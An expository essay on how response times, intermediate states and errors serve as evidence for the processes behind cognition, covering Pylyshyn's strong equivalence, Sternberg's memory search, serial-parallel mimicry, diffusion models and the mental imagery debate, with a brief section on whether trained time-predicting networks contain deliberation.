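# Response Times and Intermediate Steps as Evidence of Simulated Thinking

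## Matching the answer and matching the process

Cognitive science is the study of how people and other systems perceive, remember, calculate and decide. Much of the work is building models, which are explicit procedures, often computer programs, that reproduce something people do. A model of mental arithmetic might give the same answers as a schoolchild, including the wrong ones. It is much harder to find out whether the model reaches those answers the way the child does. Researchers study this using process data, which are measurements taken while a person works toward an answer, such as response times, eye movements, the pieces of information the person looks up, partial solutions and remarks made aloud.

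The same measurements are now used in artificial intelligence. Engineers train neural networks to predict how long a chess player will think about a move, and researchers compare the length of a language model's written reasoning with the time people need for the same problem. A close match does not by itself establish that the machine does, or contains, the thinking behind the human times, although this may be true in some cases. Psychologists and philosophers worked out the reasons well before such networks existed.

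### Two kinds of model, two kinds of equivalence

An outcome-level model aims to reproduce the answers or choices people give, without claiming to show how they reach them. A process-level model aims to reproduce the steps as well. For a shopper choosing between two cereals, a formula that predicts the purchase from price and brand is an outcome-level model. A program that inspects one box and then the other, keeps a running comparison and stops when the difference is large enough is a process-level model. Its builder has to justify how it inspects the boxes and when it stops, as well as the purchase it predicts.

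The formula may be all anyone needs to forecast sales. But merely matching a person's answers does little to explain how the person manages a task. Christopher Green, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, gives the extreme case of "explaining" how people answer questions by postulating a function that maps every question to its answer. The function would fit perfectly but would not explain how people arrive at their answers.

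Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) is also an early source for the distinction between weak and strong equivalence, which Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) were soon arguing over in print. Two systems are weakly equivalent if their inputs and outputs match, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same procedure. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller says that running the same procedure requires each intermediate state of one procedure to correspond to exactly one state of the other. Whenever one procedure goes from one state to another, the other procedure must also go between the corresponding states.

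Buller takes an example from Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It may be computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or the same formula with + 2n − n at the end instead of + n. Both formulas give the same output for every input, but a machine that doubles n and then subtracts n passes through states that the other machine never enters. Flanagan was inclined to accept both descriptions as explanations. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens between input and output, so a scientist who wants to understand the machine has to choose between them.

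The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made strong equivalence the goal of cognitive modeling. According to Dawson's *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, Pylyshyn also required the two systems to share an architecture, the set of basic operations built into them. The architecture determines what counts as a step. For example, a machine that can fetch a stored entry by name takes about the same number of steps however many entries there are, while a machine that has to move along a tape takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of entries.

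David Marr's levels of analysis, from the book *Vision* (1982), partly overlap with the distinction between weak and strong equivalence. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes how it represents the problem and what steps it takes, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register adds (computational level), it adds digit by digit and carries (algorithmic level), and it does so with gears or circuits (implementation level). Roughly, weakly equivalent systems agree at the computational level, and strongly equivalent ones also agree at the algorithmic level. The match is only approximate because Marr's computational level includes why the function suits the task, which a list of inputs and outputs does not, and because Pylyshyn used different levels (physical, symbolic, semantic),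 the top one of which concerns what a system's states are about.

### Two ways through a list of names

Suppose an alphabetical list gives a telephone number beside each name, and a program must find the number for one of the names. A scanning program checks each name from the top until it reaches the right one. With 16 names it needs between 1 and 16 checks, or 8.5 on average if every name is equally likely. With 64 names the average is 32.5. A halving program opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats until one name is left. It reduces 16 names to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so it needs about 4 checks, and about 6 for 64 names. Both programs return the same telephone number, so an observer who sees only that number cannot tell which program produced it.

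An observer with a stopwatch can do better. Quadrupling the length of the list adds 24 checks to the scan and 2 to the halving. This growth matters more than the raw durations, which depend on the machine. If the halving program ran on a computer that took five times as long for each check, it would need 20 units of time for the short list, while the scan would need 8.5, so the halving might seem to require more checks. On the long list, the halving would need 30 units and the scan 32.5. Times within a single list also differ, because the scan takes much longer for Young than for Abbott, while the halving takes about as long for both.

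Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, turns this into a criterion. Two programs are "complexity equivalent" if the amount of work they do varies in the same way with every property of the input, down to the individual items, even if one does more work overall. Complexity equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. The criterion yields relative complexity evidence when applied to people, who should take longer on the items that require more work from the model. Dawson gives the example of visual search. People find a red shape among green ones equally fast however many green ones there are, but they take longer to find a red circle among red squares and green circles as more shapes are added. This led Anne Treisman to propose that early visual processing registers single features all at once, while attention has to move from place to place to find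 a combination.

Programs can be compared by their intermediate states as well as their times. After two checks on the 16-name list, the scanning program has 14 names left to consider and the halving program has 4. To study intermediate states in people, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had them think aloud. One person worked on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. Newell and Simon used the spoken record to draw a graph of 238 states of knowledge, then wrote a program of 14 condition-and-action rules that accounted for about 80% of the graph. The fit is striking, but the rules were derived from the same record they had to fit. More generally, as Pylyshyn concedes, people who think aloud leave out steps, and some of what they report is rationalization after the fact.

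Errors also help distinguish processes. If somebody files one name in the wrong place, the scan will still find it, but the halving may miss it. In experiments on reading letters, Dawson and Richard Harshman found that people mistook E for F more often than F for E. They took this as a sign that recognition works by accumulating strokes, since a reader who misses the bottom stroke of an E is left with an F.

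In Pylyshyn's remaining test, the experimenter changes what a person believes and checks whether the pattern of behavior changes with it. If it changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief, the pattern comes from the person's knowledge and not from the fixed architecture. *What is Cognitive Science* illustrates this with an imaginary box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer signal, when the order flips. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". One could easily write a program that reproduces the pattern and learn almost nothing about the box. If the box sends German words instead, the pattern disappears with no change to the wiring. Pylyshyn used the test mainly against experiments on mental images, where people may be reproducing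 durations they already know.

### Taking a time and printing a time

A third program uses a table. To build it, someone ran the scanning program once on every name and recorded the telephone number and the time the scan took, at 10 milliseconds per check. The table program fetches the entry for a name in a single step, however long the list, and prints the number and the recorded time. The printed times average 85 milliseconds for the 16-name list and 325 for the 64-name list. They match the scanning program's times for every name, even though the table program does not scan the list.

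Predicted time is a duration that a model gives as an output, however much work it did to produce it. Processing work is how much the model itself does on an item, such as the number of search steps it takes or words it writes. In the table program, predicted time increases with the length of the list, while processing work stays at one. A claim that a model "matches human response times" may refer to either quantity, and the two kinds of match support very different conclusions.

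Pylyshyn argues that a model that merely calculates a response time and outputs it with an answer does not explain the process, however well both fit the data. Daniel Weiskopf, in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, writes that response times can be treated as behavior that a model has to generate or as direct measurements of how long mental operations last. Pylyshyn rejects both views and treats response times as tools for choosing between hypotheses about which computation a person performs. A longer time then counts as evidence of more steps, on the assumption that more steps take longer.

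The table program would also fail an intervention test, in which a researcher changes an input or an internal state and checks whether the output changes as the proposed process requires. If Young is moved from the bottom of the 16-name list to the top, the scan takes 10 milliseconds, but the table program still prints 160 until someone updates the table.

### Can times decide anything without the brain?

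All of this assumes that a duration can be evidence about steps. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behavior alone cannot settle which of two behaviorally equivalent models is correct, and Buller applies a version of this argument to the evidence Pylyshyn relies on. A computational theory specifies the number of steps but not how long they take, because the same procedure runs faster on some machines than on others. Laboratory experiments measure only the durations. Verbal reports don't provide the missing step counts, because someone who truthfully reports noticing that a rule of logic applied has reported the result of many smaller steps, and many different procedures could have led to it. Inferring steps from durations therefore depends on the assumption that more steps take more time. Buller sees no warrant for that assumption if the same mental step can be one kind of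 brain event today and a very different kind tomorrow.

The list of names shows why this matters. If people needed 8.5 units of time for 16 names and 32.5 for 64, they would seem to be scanning. But a defender of halving can answer that each cut takes 2.1 units on the short list and 5.4 on the long one because different tissue carries it out, and nothing in the halving procedure forbids this. Buller would require each theory to specify which kind of brain state corresponds to each kind of step, which would fix the durations in advance. Buller doesn't dismiss response times, but concludes that psychologists who use them have already committed themselves to such a matching and cannot do their work independently of neuroscience.

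Pylyshyn replies that the general argument would apply equally to physics. There too, unlimited numbers of theories fit any finite set of observations, yet no one concludes that the shape of the earth is unknowable. A theory must not, however, have as many adjustable quantities as data points, and the rescued halving theory does. For a list of 256 names, scanning predicts 128.5 units with the same one unit per check as before, but halving needs yet another value, about 16 units per cut, to match. Weiskopf adds that the duration of a step must also be consistent with other experiments. If a different task uses the same step but points to a different duration, the original figure is in doubt. Physiology can further narrow the range of possible durations.

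I think the reply mostly succeeds.

Buller is right that the link between steps and time is an extra hypothesis, and Pylyshyn grants that it could be false. But it requires only that a given step take roughly the same time on each occasion. Each kind of step need not correspond to one kind of physical event, because physically different events can take the same amount of time. Experiments can support the hypothesis for a particular task without identifying the neurons involved.

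In a footnote, Buller raises a more serious problem for the study of deliberation. The durations of consciously controlled processes vary with distraction, fatigue and nerves, so response times are a better guide to fast, automatic processes than to slow, deliberate ones. Pylyshyn is similarly cautious. He is most confident of identifying basic operations when each takes about 20 to 100 milliseconds, which is far shorter than a chess player's two minutes.

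### What a trained predictor might contain

Engineers train a neural network to predict response times rather than writing a table into it by hand. They give it many problems along with the times people took, and a training procedure adjusts its internal connections until its predictions come close to those times. Must a network that predicts these times well carry out, or represent, the deliberation that produced them?

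Accurate predictions for new problems rule out a plain lookup table, but not other shortcuts. A network trained on scan times from alphabetical lists could learn that names beginning with Y take longer to find than names beginning with B. It would then predict decent times for names outside its training data without performing a scan, and only shuffling the list would reveal the shortcut.

Buller's objection is weaker for artificial networks than for people, because researchers can record and change every internal state of a network. They should look for states that represent the options under consideration and affect the output. In the scan, these states would represent the names already checked, and in chess, they would represent candidate moves and the likely replies. If researchers change such a state to represent a different option, the predicted time or the chosen move should change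 accordingly. Without this requirement, the standard would be too easy to meet, because a network can contain plenty of information that doesn't affect its output.

A system can represent deliberation without carrying it out. A chess coach may correctly predict that a pupil will hesitate between two captures, and even for how long, without working out which capture is better. The prediction depends on the coach's understanding of the pupil's options, and would change if one of the captures were no longer possible. Similarly, a network's predicted times could depend on the options it represents, while the amount of computation it performs hardly varies from one position to the next.

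## Memory search: one pattern of times, two opposite processes

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), the psychologist Saul Sternberg reported how long people took to search a memorized list of up to six digits. The times looked just like those for scanning down a list of names, and Sternberg inferred that people search the memorized list one digit at a time. Within a few years, other psychologists had worked out that searching all the digits at once can produce the same times.

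### Thirty-eight milliseconds per digit

Eight students at the University of Pennsylvania provided the data for the first experiment. On each trial a student saw one to six digits, one after another, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it hadn't, then tried to recall the series in order. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so Sternberg could assume they usually had the right digits in memory.

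The mean response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line, at 397 milliseconds plus 37.9 for each digit in the list. Sternberg took the 397 milliseconds to cover everything that doesn't depend on list length, such as registering the test digit and moving the lever, and the 37.9 to be the time for one comparison. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for 180 trials and didn't have to recall it afterwards. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, so extended practice with a set had not made the search faster.

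A search that goes digit by digit could stop as soon as it finds the test digit. For a list of n digits, it would then make (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average before a "yes" (3.5 for six digits) and n before a "no", so the line for "yes" should be half as steep, but it wasn't in either experiment. In the second experiment the two slopes differed by 1.6 milliseconds, well within the margin of error. In the first they differed by 9.6, but mainly because the students were unusually quick to say "yes" to a one-digit list, and for two to six digits the difference was a negligible 3.1. Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it runs to the end of the list even after a match. This could be efficient if checking whether a match has occurred is slow, because checking after every digit would then take more time than stopping early saved.

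The students said they had silently rehearsed the digits. Sternberg's search covers 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as many as people can say to themselves, so the rehearsal they reported was probably not the search.

Small changes to the task can alter the result. Sternberg (1967), in *Retrieval of contextual information from memory*, asked people to name the item that came after the test item in the list. The times again rose in a straight line, but now they suggested a search that stops at the match and covers only about four items a second. In *Effect of a simple experimental control*, people who had to recall the digits after answering were slower than people who did not, and their "yes" times followed a curve of a different shape. Recall cannot fully explain the 38-millisecond slope, since Sternberg found the same slope without it. But the argument for an exhaustive search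 depends on the shape of the "yes" curve.

### The same line from a parallel search

Sternberg considered whether people might compare the test digit with all the memorized digits at once. Suppose that each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, with random variation, and that its speed doesn't depend on how many others are running. People can answer only after the slowest comparison finishes, and the slowest of six tends to take longer than the slowest of two, so this search also slows down as the list grows.

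However, a parallel search with independent comparisons doesn't slow down enough as digits are added to match Sternberg's results. If the durations are exponential, meaning that an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has been running, the average time to finish all n comparisons is 38 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). That gives 38 milliseconds for one digit, 57 for two, 79 for four and 93 for six. The curve flattens, rising by only 55 milliseconds between one digit and six, whereas Sternberg's line rises by 190. He ruled out parallel searches with independent comparisons by using a more general upper limit that doesn't depend on exponential durations.

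But comparisons may compete for limited mental capacity. Suppose the total rate of work is v, shared equally among the comparisons still running. If k are unfinished, each runs at rate v/k and has a probability of (v/k)h of finishing within a very short time h. The probability that one of the k finishes is k × (v/k)h, or vh. This doesn't depend on k, so the average wait for the next completion is 1/v at every stage. A list of n digits takes n such waits, so the search lasts n/v on average.

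Setting 1/v to 38 milliseconds reproduces Sternberg's slope. With four digits, each comparison starts at a quarter of full speed and would take 152 milliseconds on average if it stayed there, but the first of the four to finish takes only 38 on average. The remaining three then speed up because they share the same capacity among fewer comparisons, so the next one finishes after another 38 on average. All four take an average of 152 milliseconds, the same as in a serial search with comparisons of 38 milliseconds each. If the serial comparisons also have exponential durations, both totals are the sum of n independent waits with the same distribution, so the two searches produce the same spread of response times as well as the same average. If both searches run to the end before any answer, the slopes for "yes" and "no" are equal in both.

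Atkinson, Holmgren and Juola (1969), in *Processing time as influenced by the number of elements*, proposed a parallel model of this kind after an experiment on visual search. Eight Stanford students looked for a given letter in a row of one to five letters, and their response times rose by about 24 milliseconds per letter for "yes" answers and 26 for "no". A serial exhaustive search and a parallel search with a fixed amount of "processing energy" both fitted these results well. The parallel model's predictions were the same whether the letters still being processed shared the energy equally or unequally.

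This is mimicry, in which two different processes predict the same data. James Townsend proved some of the early results and later extended them with theorems for wide classes of serial and parallel models. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that a parallel machine made of wires, gears or neurons still works differently from a serial one, and that only the mathematical descriptions of their response times coincide. The two machines pass through different states, so they are not strongly equivalent.

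Townsend argued that a rising straight line primarily shows limited capacity. A flat line is more informative, because a serial search could produce one only if each comparison sped up in exact proportion to the number of items. Some researchers defended the serial interpretation of rising lines as simpler. Townsend replied that practice can make a rising line nearly flat, and that it may be simpler to suppose that practice increased the capacity of a parallel search than that it turned a serial search into a parallel one.

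### Slowing one comparison at a time

Logan (1978), in *Attention demands of visual search*, wrote that the mimicry proofs had left research on search in "a state of seemingly permanent uncertainty". He had twelve people look for an A or a V among 4, 8 or 12 letters, and on half the trials they also had to press a button when they heard a tone. With more letters, responses to the tone stayed slow for longer, but the maximum slowing did not increase. This result, together with earlier experiments, favored a parallel search that doesn't use up attention as letters are added. But Logan had to assume that something else in the task, perhaps holding an unfamiliar set of responses ready, occupies attention until the person answers.

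A test with repeated targets shows how specific such evidence has to be. If every item in a display is a target, a person can answer as soon as one comparison finishes. A serial search then takes the same time however many targets there are, while a parallel search with independent comparisons gets faster, because the fastest of several comparisons tends to finish sooner than a single one would. Townsend notes that many limited-capacity parallel models also predict this speedup, but the sharing model derived above does not. Its first comparison finishes after 38 milliseconds on average for any number of targets, so it mimics the serial search here too.

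Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, separate the order of processing from three properties that researchers have often confused with it: when the search stops, whether the comparisons depend on one another, and how capacity changes with load. Researchers can measure capacity with the capacity coefficient. For a task in which either of two targets is enough for a "yes", it is

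C(t) = ln S₁₂(t) / ln[S₁(t) × S₂(t)]

The survivor function, S(t), is the share of responses still to come at time t. S₁₂ is for trials with both targets, and S₁ and S₂ are for trials with one. Independent parallel comparisons of unlimited capacity give C(t) = 1. If the time for seeing and moving is left out, the sharing model and the exponential serial model both give 1/2, so the coefficient reflects their limited capacity but doesn't distinguish them. Little, Eidels, Fific and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the influence of distractors on workload capacity*, show that the coefficient is even harder to interpret when a distractor accompanies the single target, since limited-capacity models can then give values of 1 or more. They propose comparing distractors that are easy to tell from the target with distractors that are hard to tell from it.

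Factorial experiments instead keep the number of items fixed and make each comparison easier or harder separately. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) explains the assumption behind them, which is called selective influence. It holds that one change to the task affects only one part of the process and a second change affects only the other.

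Suppose a search makes two comparisons, each taking 30 milliseconds when it is easy and 50 when it is hard. A serial exhaustive search takes 60 milliseconds if both are easy, 80 if one is hard and 100 if both are hard. Making the second comparison hard adds 20 milliseconds whether or not the first is hard. A parallel search that waits for both comparisons takes 30 milliseconds if both are easy and 50 otherwise, so making the second comparison hard adds nothing if the first is already hard. A parallel search that stops when the first comparison finishes takes 50 milliseconds if both are hard and 30 otherwise.

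The mean interaction contrast expresses this in one number. Writing L for a slow (hard) comparison and H for a fast (easy) one, it is the mean time for LL, minus LH, minus HL, plus HH. It comes to 0 for the serial search, −20 for the parallel search that waits and +20 for the one that stops early. The survivor interaction contrast makes the same calculation at every moment:

SIC(t) = [S_LL(t) − S_LH(t)] − [S_HL(t) − S_HH(t)]

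For the serial exhaustive search in the example, SIC(t) is −1 between 60 and 80 milliseconds, when only the HH trials have finished, and +1 between 80 and 100, when only the LL trials are still running. Real durations vary, which smooths these steps into a curve, but the curve's general shape doesn't depend on how the durations are distributed. The table includes a coactive process, in which the decision is based on the pooled evidence from both items.

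| Process | Mean contrast | SIC(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, stops at first completion | Zero | Zero throughout |
| Serial, exhaustive | Zero | Negative, then positive, with equal areas |
| Parallel, stops at first completion | Positive | Positive throughout |
| Parallel, exhaustive | Negative | Negative throughout |
| Coactive | Positive | A small dip below zero, then a larger positive part |

Researchers in Belgrade applied this design to memory search with five people, who memorized two nonsense words, such as MAL and NAM, and then saw a test word. Comparing the test word with a memorized word was slow when the two sounded similar. On trials where the answer was "no", one person's curves looked serial and another's looked parallel, whether the test word came 0.7 or 2 seconds after the memorized ones. The other three people's curves looked serial after the short delay and parallel after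 the long one. The group's average times would have suggested that everybody searched serially. At two seconds, the delay Sternberg had used, four of the five showed the parallel pattern, although two nonsense words are a rather different memory load from six digits.

A parallel search can also produce the serial signature if its comparisons share capacity. Suppose there are two comparisons, and each would take 30 milliseconds alone if easy and 50 if hard. If the first is easy and the second hard, each runs at half speed until the easy one finishes at 60 milliseconds. The hard one then has 20 milliseconds of work left and finishes at 80. The totals for the four combinations are 60, 80, 80 and 100, exactly as in the serial search, and the survivor contrast is the same too. This model violates selective influence, because making the first comparison hard also delays the second, from 80 milliseconds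 to 100. A curve that is negative throughout is therefore good evidence against a serial search, provided the changes act separately. The serial curve is weaker evidence against a parallel search in which the comparisons compete for capacity.

### Choices, errors and the spread of times

The search models described so far predict response times for answers that are nearly always right. The drift diffusion model also predicts mistakes. Roger Ratcliff applied it to memory in 1978, with one noisy comparison for each memorized item, all running at once. A single match is enough for a "yes", but a "no" can come only after every comparison has ended in a mismatch.

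In a single two-way decision, a running total of evidence starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. On average it drifts toward one boundary, but with random variation along the way, and the first boundary it reaches determines the answer. The drift rate represents the quality of the evidence, and the distance between the boundaries represents caution. The starting point can favor one answer. Nondecision time covers what happens before and after the evidence accumulates, such as seeing the stimulus and pressing a key.

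Choices alone leave these quantities badly confused. Let a be the separation of the boundaries and d the drift rate, with the starting point midway and the random movement scaled to a variance of one unit per second. The two main predictions are

probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−ad))

mean decision time = (a / 2d) × (1 − e^(−ad)) / (1 + e^(−ad))

Accuracy depends only on the product of a and d. A person with a = 1.5 and d = 1.5 is right 90% of the time and takes 0.4 seconds to decide. A more cautious person with poorer evidence, with a = 3 and d = 0.75, is right just as often but takes 1.6 seconds. The mean time distinguishes these two people unless the first also takes 1.2 seconds longer to see the stimulus and press the key. Even then, the full distribution of times distinguishes them, because the extra 1.2 seconds delays every one of the first person's responses equally, while the cautious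 person makes about a tenth of their decisions in under half a second.

With a central starting point and no variation between trials, the model predicts that wrong and right answers have the same average time and the same spread of times. People's errors are often slower than their correct answers in difficult tasks, and faster when they are hurrying. Modelers therefore let both the drift rate and the starting point vary from trial to trial. The first produces slow errors and the second produces fast ones. Modelers usually assume that drift rates follow a bell curve.

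### Can such a model fit anything?

Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov examined that last assumption in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (2014). They proved that if the variation between trials can take any form, the diffusion model can match every possible pattern of choices and response times. The same is true of the linear ballistic accumulator, a related model in which evidence for each answer grows at a constant rate.

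If a modeler makes the random movement within a trial negligible, evidence grows steadily toward a boundary. With the boundary 100 units away, a response after 500 milliseconds requires a growth rate of 0.2 units per millisecond, and one after 800 milliseconds requires 0.125. A negative rate leads to the other answer. For any set of observed choices and times, the modeler can calculate the growth rates that would have produced them and declare those rates to be the distribution. The fit is perfect, but it explains about as much as the table program's printed times, because the growth rates just restate the observed times.

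Assumptions about which parameter an experiment changes don't help much if the growth rates can differ freely between conditions. It does help to assume that telling people to be fast or careful changes only the boundaries, not the growth rates. Steady growth would then give the same accuracy under both instructions, because the direction of growth decides the answer. But people usually make fewer mistakes when they take more care. Jones and Dzhafarov doubt that the instructions change only the boundaries, because people who are hurrying may also take in the evidence differently.

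Philip Smith, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon replied in the same year that a diffusion model with almost no diffusion is a different theory. In the standard model, response times vary mainly because of random movement within a trial, and variation between trials plays a limited role. Andrew Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown objected that nobody had proposed the infinitely flexible model in the proof, and that the models researchers use can fail. Ratcliff had shown this in 2002 by inventing plausible data sets that the standard diffusion model couldn't fit.

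The standard model is therefore testable, but its critics had asked which of its assumptions make it testable. A good fit supports the noisy accumulation of evidence only in combination with a particular distribution of drift rates, which modelers had mostly chosen for convenience. In their answer to the two replies, Jones and Dzhafarov described a simulation that kept growth rates the same under different instructions, allowed their distribution only one peak, and retained as much random movement as in earlier fits of the standard model. Even within these much tighter limits, models with different theoretical assumptions could still mimic each other.

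## Mental images: times that people can match by knowing how long things take

In the dispute about memory search, nobody doubted that people's response times came from comparing the digits; the disagreement was about how people compared them. Experiments on mental images raise a further problem, because people told to imagine a movement may already know roughly how long it would take, and their times may reflect that knowledge.

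### Turning blocks and crossing an island

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Every drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed only in orientation, by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and were wrong on only 3.2% of trials.

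For pairs with the same shape, the mean response time rose linearly with the angle between them, from about 1 second when the orientations were equal to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The average slope was equivalent to turning the object at roughly 60 degrees per second. Some pairs differed by a turn of the flat drawing, like a photograph turned on a table, and others by a turn in depth, which changes the lengths and angles of the lines on the page. The slope was nearly the same for both, so people were probably not just comparing lines. All eight participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain rate.

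Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, ran a similar experiment with distance. Eleven students learned a map of an island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake, and redrew it until every landmark was within 0.64 centimeters of its proper place. They then pictured the map, focused on one landmark and heard a word. If the word named another landmark, they had to imagine a black speck flying straight to it and press a button when it arrived. The 21 pairs of landmarks were all different distances apart, and the correlation between distance and mean response time was 0.97. A control group, which only had to say as fast as possible whether the second landmark was on the map, answered more quickly and showed a correlation of 0.09.

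In a related experiment, people pictured a face, focused on the mouth and then checked the eyes. When they pictured the face at half size, each additional 2.54 centimeters between the mouth and eyes on the original drawing added 109 milliseconds to the response time. Responses generally took longer for larger imagined faces. In another experiment, which used letters along a line, response times rose with distance even when no other letter lay in between. A plain list of letters would not explain this effect.

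Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that mental images preserve distances and that attention has to cross those distances. The psychologist Fred Attneave, quoted by Pylyshyn (1979) in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, likewise thought it beyond reasonable doubt that a rotating image passes through every intermediate orientation.

A later experiment tested more directly whether a mental image passes through intermediate orientations. People imagined a shape turning, and a test shape appeared partway through. They answered fastest when it was in the orientation their image should have reached by then, even if they had never been tested on that orientation before. The further it was from the expected orientation, the longer they took. They could not have gained this advantage just by waiting a plausible time before pressing the button. This makes the result better evidence of intermediate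 states than a straight-line increase in response time with angle, although it doesn't show whether those states resemble pictures.

### What "imagine" asks people to do

Pylyshyn's first objection was that a program using only descriptions could easily produce the same times. For example, it could store a block figure as a list of the directions in which its arms point. It would add 10 degrees to each direction, check whether the list now matches the other figure, and repeat. A difference of 60 degrees would take six rounds and a difference of 120 degrees would take twelve, so the times would rise in a straight line. As in the mimicry proofs for memory search, we can't identify the process from the straight line. But this program does pass through intermediate orientations, so whether a process has intermediate steps is a separate question from whether it uses a picture. The imagery debate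 was mostly about whether people use pictures.

For the island, a program could keep the landmarks in a list, with a blank entry for each centimeter between them, and move along the list at a constant speed. Kosslyn and colleagues rejected this possibility because of their control group. If people had found landmarks by moving along such a list, greater distances should have slowed them down even when they weren't told to scan. But someone could also have a simple list of what is on the island and use it to check whether there is a well.

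Pylyshyn's main argument is that people take an instruction to imagine an event as a request to make it resemble the real one. In *Mental imagery* (2002), he gives the example of imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. If the imagined performance doesn't last about a minute, the person has not done what the experimenter asked. The minute comes from real performances, and is little evidence of how the mind stores music. In the same way, people who imagine a speck flying across an island try to imitate a real flight, which takes longer over greater distances.

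He attributes this to tacit knowledge, which people can use without necessarily being able to state it, as they use the grammar of their own language. Here it is knowledge of what an event would look like, including how long it would last. It does not include guesses about what the experimenter hopes to find or theories about how the mind works, so people could produce a straight line honestly. Nobody in the map experiment reported suspecting the hypothesis, which is some evidence against guessing but not against tacit knowledge.

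A simpler case is imagining a yellow filter on top of a blue one. Real filters let green light through where they overlap, but people who don't know how filters combine usually imagine the wrong color. People can also imagine the overlap in any color they like. The imagined color therefore depends on what they know or choose, and it would be odd to explain it by how images encode color.

Pylyshyn's test can be applied here by changing people's beliefs, goals or understanding of the task and seeing whether the pattern changes. For example, a short lesson on filters should change the color they imagine. Pylyshyn calls patterns that respond sensibly to such changes cognitively penetrable, and argued in 1981 that any explanation of them must refer, at least in part, to what people believe and want. The test is less informative when the pattern does not change, because people often keep a belief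 after someone tells them it is false.

### Getting across the island without the journey

Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon repeated the map experiment using a map with lights at the landmarks. People could switch the lights on and off, and each light went out when the next came on. They then imagined the map and pressed a button each time they could "see" the next light. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the lights.

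In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, heard the name of a second place, and gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first. Unlike Kosslyn's control group, they needed the map's layout to answer, not just a list of landmarks. The distance between the two places still had no effect on their response times.

Other researchers added signposts to a map, giving misleading mileages between the landmarks, and these mileages influenced scanning times. This is close to an ideal test of penetrability, because the signposts changed what people believed about the distances without changing where the landmarks were on the map.

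The results with lights and compass directions are weaker evidence for Pylyshyn. They show that people can go from one imagined place to another without crossing the space between, but when people do cross it, the distance may still determine how long they take, just as it does when someone walks to a friend's house instead of telephoning. Pylyshyn replies that people can imagine scanning fast, slowly or with a detour, as they please. The disagreement is then about whether imagined movement has an inherent top speed. The people who compared block figures said that it did, but that was only their impression.

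### Rotation in pieces

The tacit-knowledge argument fits the rotation experiment less well. In the island experiment, people could know that the well was on the map before the speck started moving, so they could have just waited before pressing the button. In the rotation experiment, people had to work out whether two block figures matched, which they could not have done by waiting three seconds. They also were not told to rotate anything. Whatever they did to find the answer took longer at larger angles.

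Pylyshyn's experiments on rotation tested whether people turn the whole image first and compare it afterwards. If they do, then

response time = a + θ/r + c

where a is the time for seeing the figures and pressing a key, θ is the angle, r is the rate of rotation and c is the time for the comparison. A harder comparison should increase c, adding the same amount at every angle without changing the slope.

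Four people judged whether a three-line fragment was part of a six-line figure shown at a different angle. The slope of response time against angle corresponded to a rotation rate of 121 degrees per second when the fragment formed a natural part of the figure, but only 54 when it did not. At 105 degrees, the rotation time θ/r is therefore about 0.9 seconds for natural parts and 1.9 seconds for the other fragments. Practice also made the slope shallower. The sample was small, and all four people had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment, but each showed the same overall pattern.

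Pylyshyn concluded that people turn and check a figure piece by piece. He noted that eye movements recorded while people compared the original block figures also suggested a series of separate operations. On this account, the rate of 60 degrees per second reflects several operations, some of which depend on what the person is looking for, rather than the speed of a single turning image. Pylyshyn accepted that individual parts of an image might still turn through intermediate positions.

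### Estimated times and produced times

If people know how long scanning should take, they should be able to estimate the results of a scanning experiment without doing it. According to Pinker, Choate and Finke's *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory* (1984), Mitchell and Richman tested this in 1980 by telling people that a typical scanning experiment measures response times over different distances and asking how the two would be related. People predicted the straight line found in actual experiments, but their estimates of the scanning rate were off by about a factor of ten.

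Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker had meanwhile designed a task whose instructions never mentioned images, scanning or movement. People saw a few dots, which then disappeared. An arrow appeared in the blank field, and people had to say whether it pointed to where a dot had been. Their response times increased linearly with the distance from the arrow to the dot. But if they learned the arrow's location early enough, they were equally fast at all distances, apparently because they had already worked out the direction of each dot. This may also explain the compass experiment, where people knew their starting place before they heard the second place.

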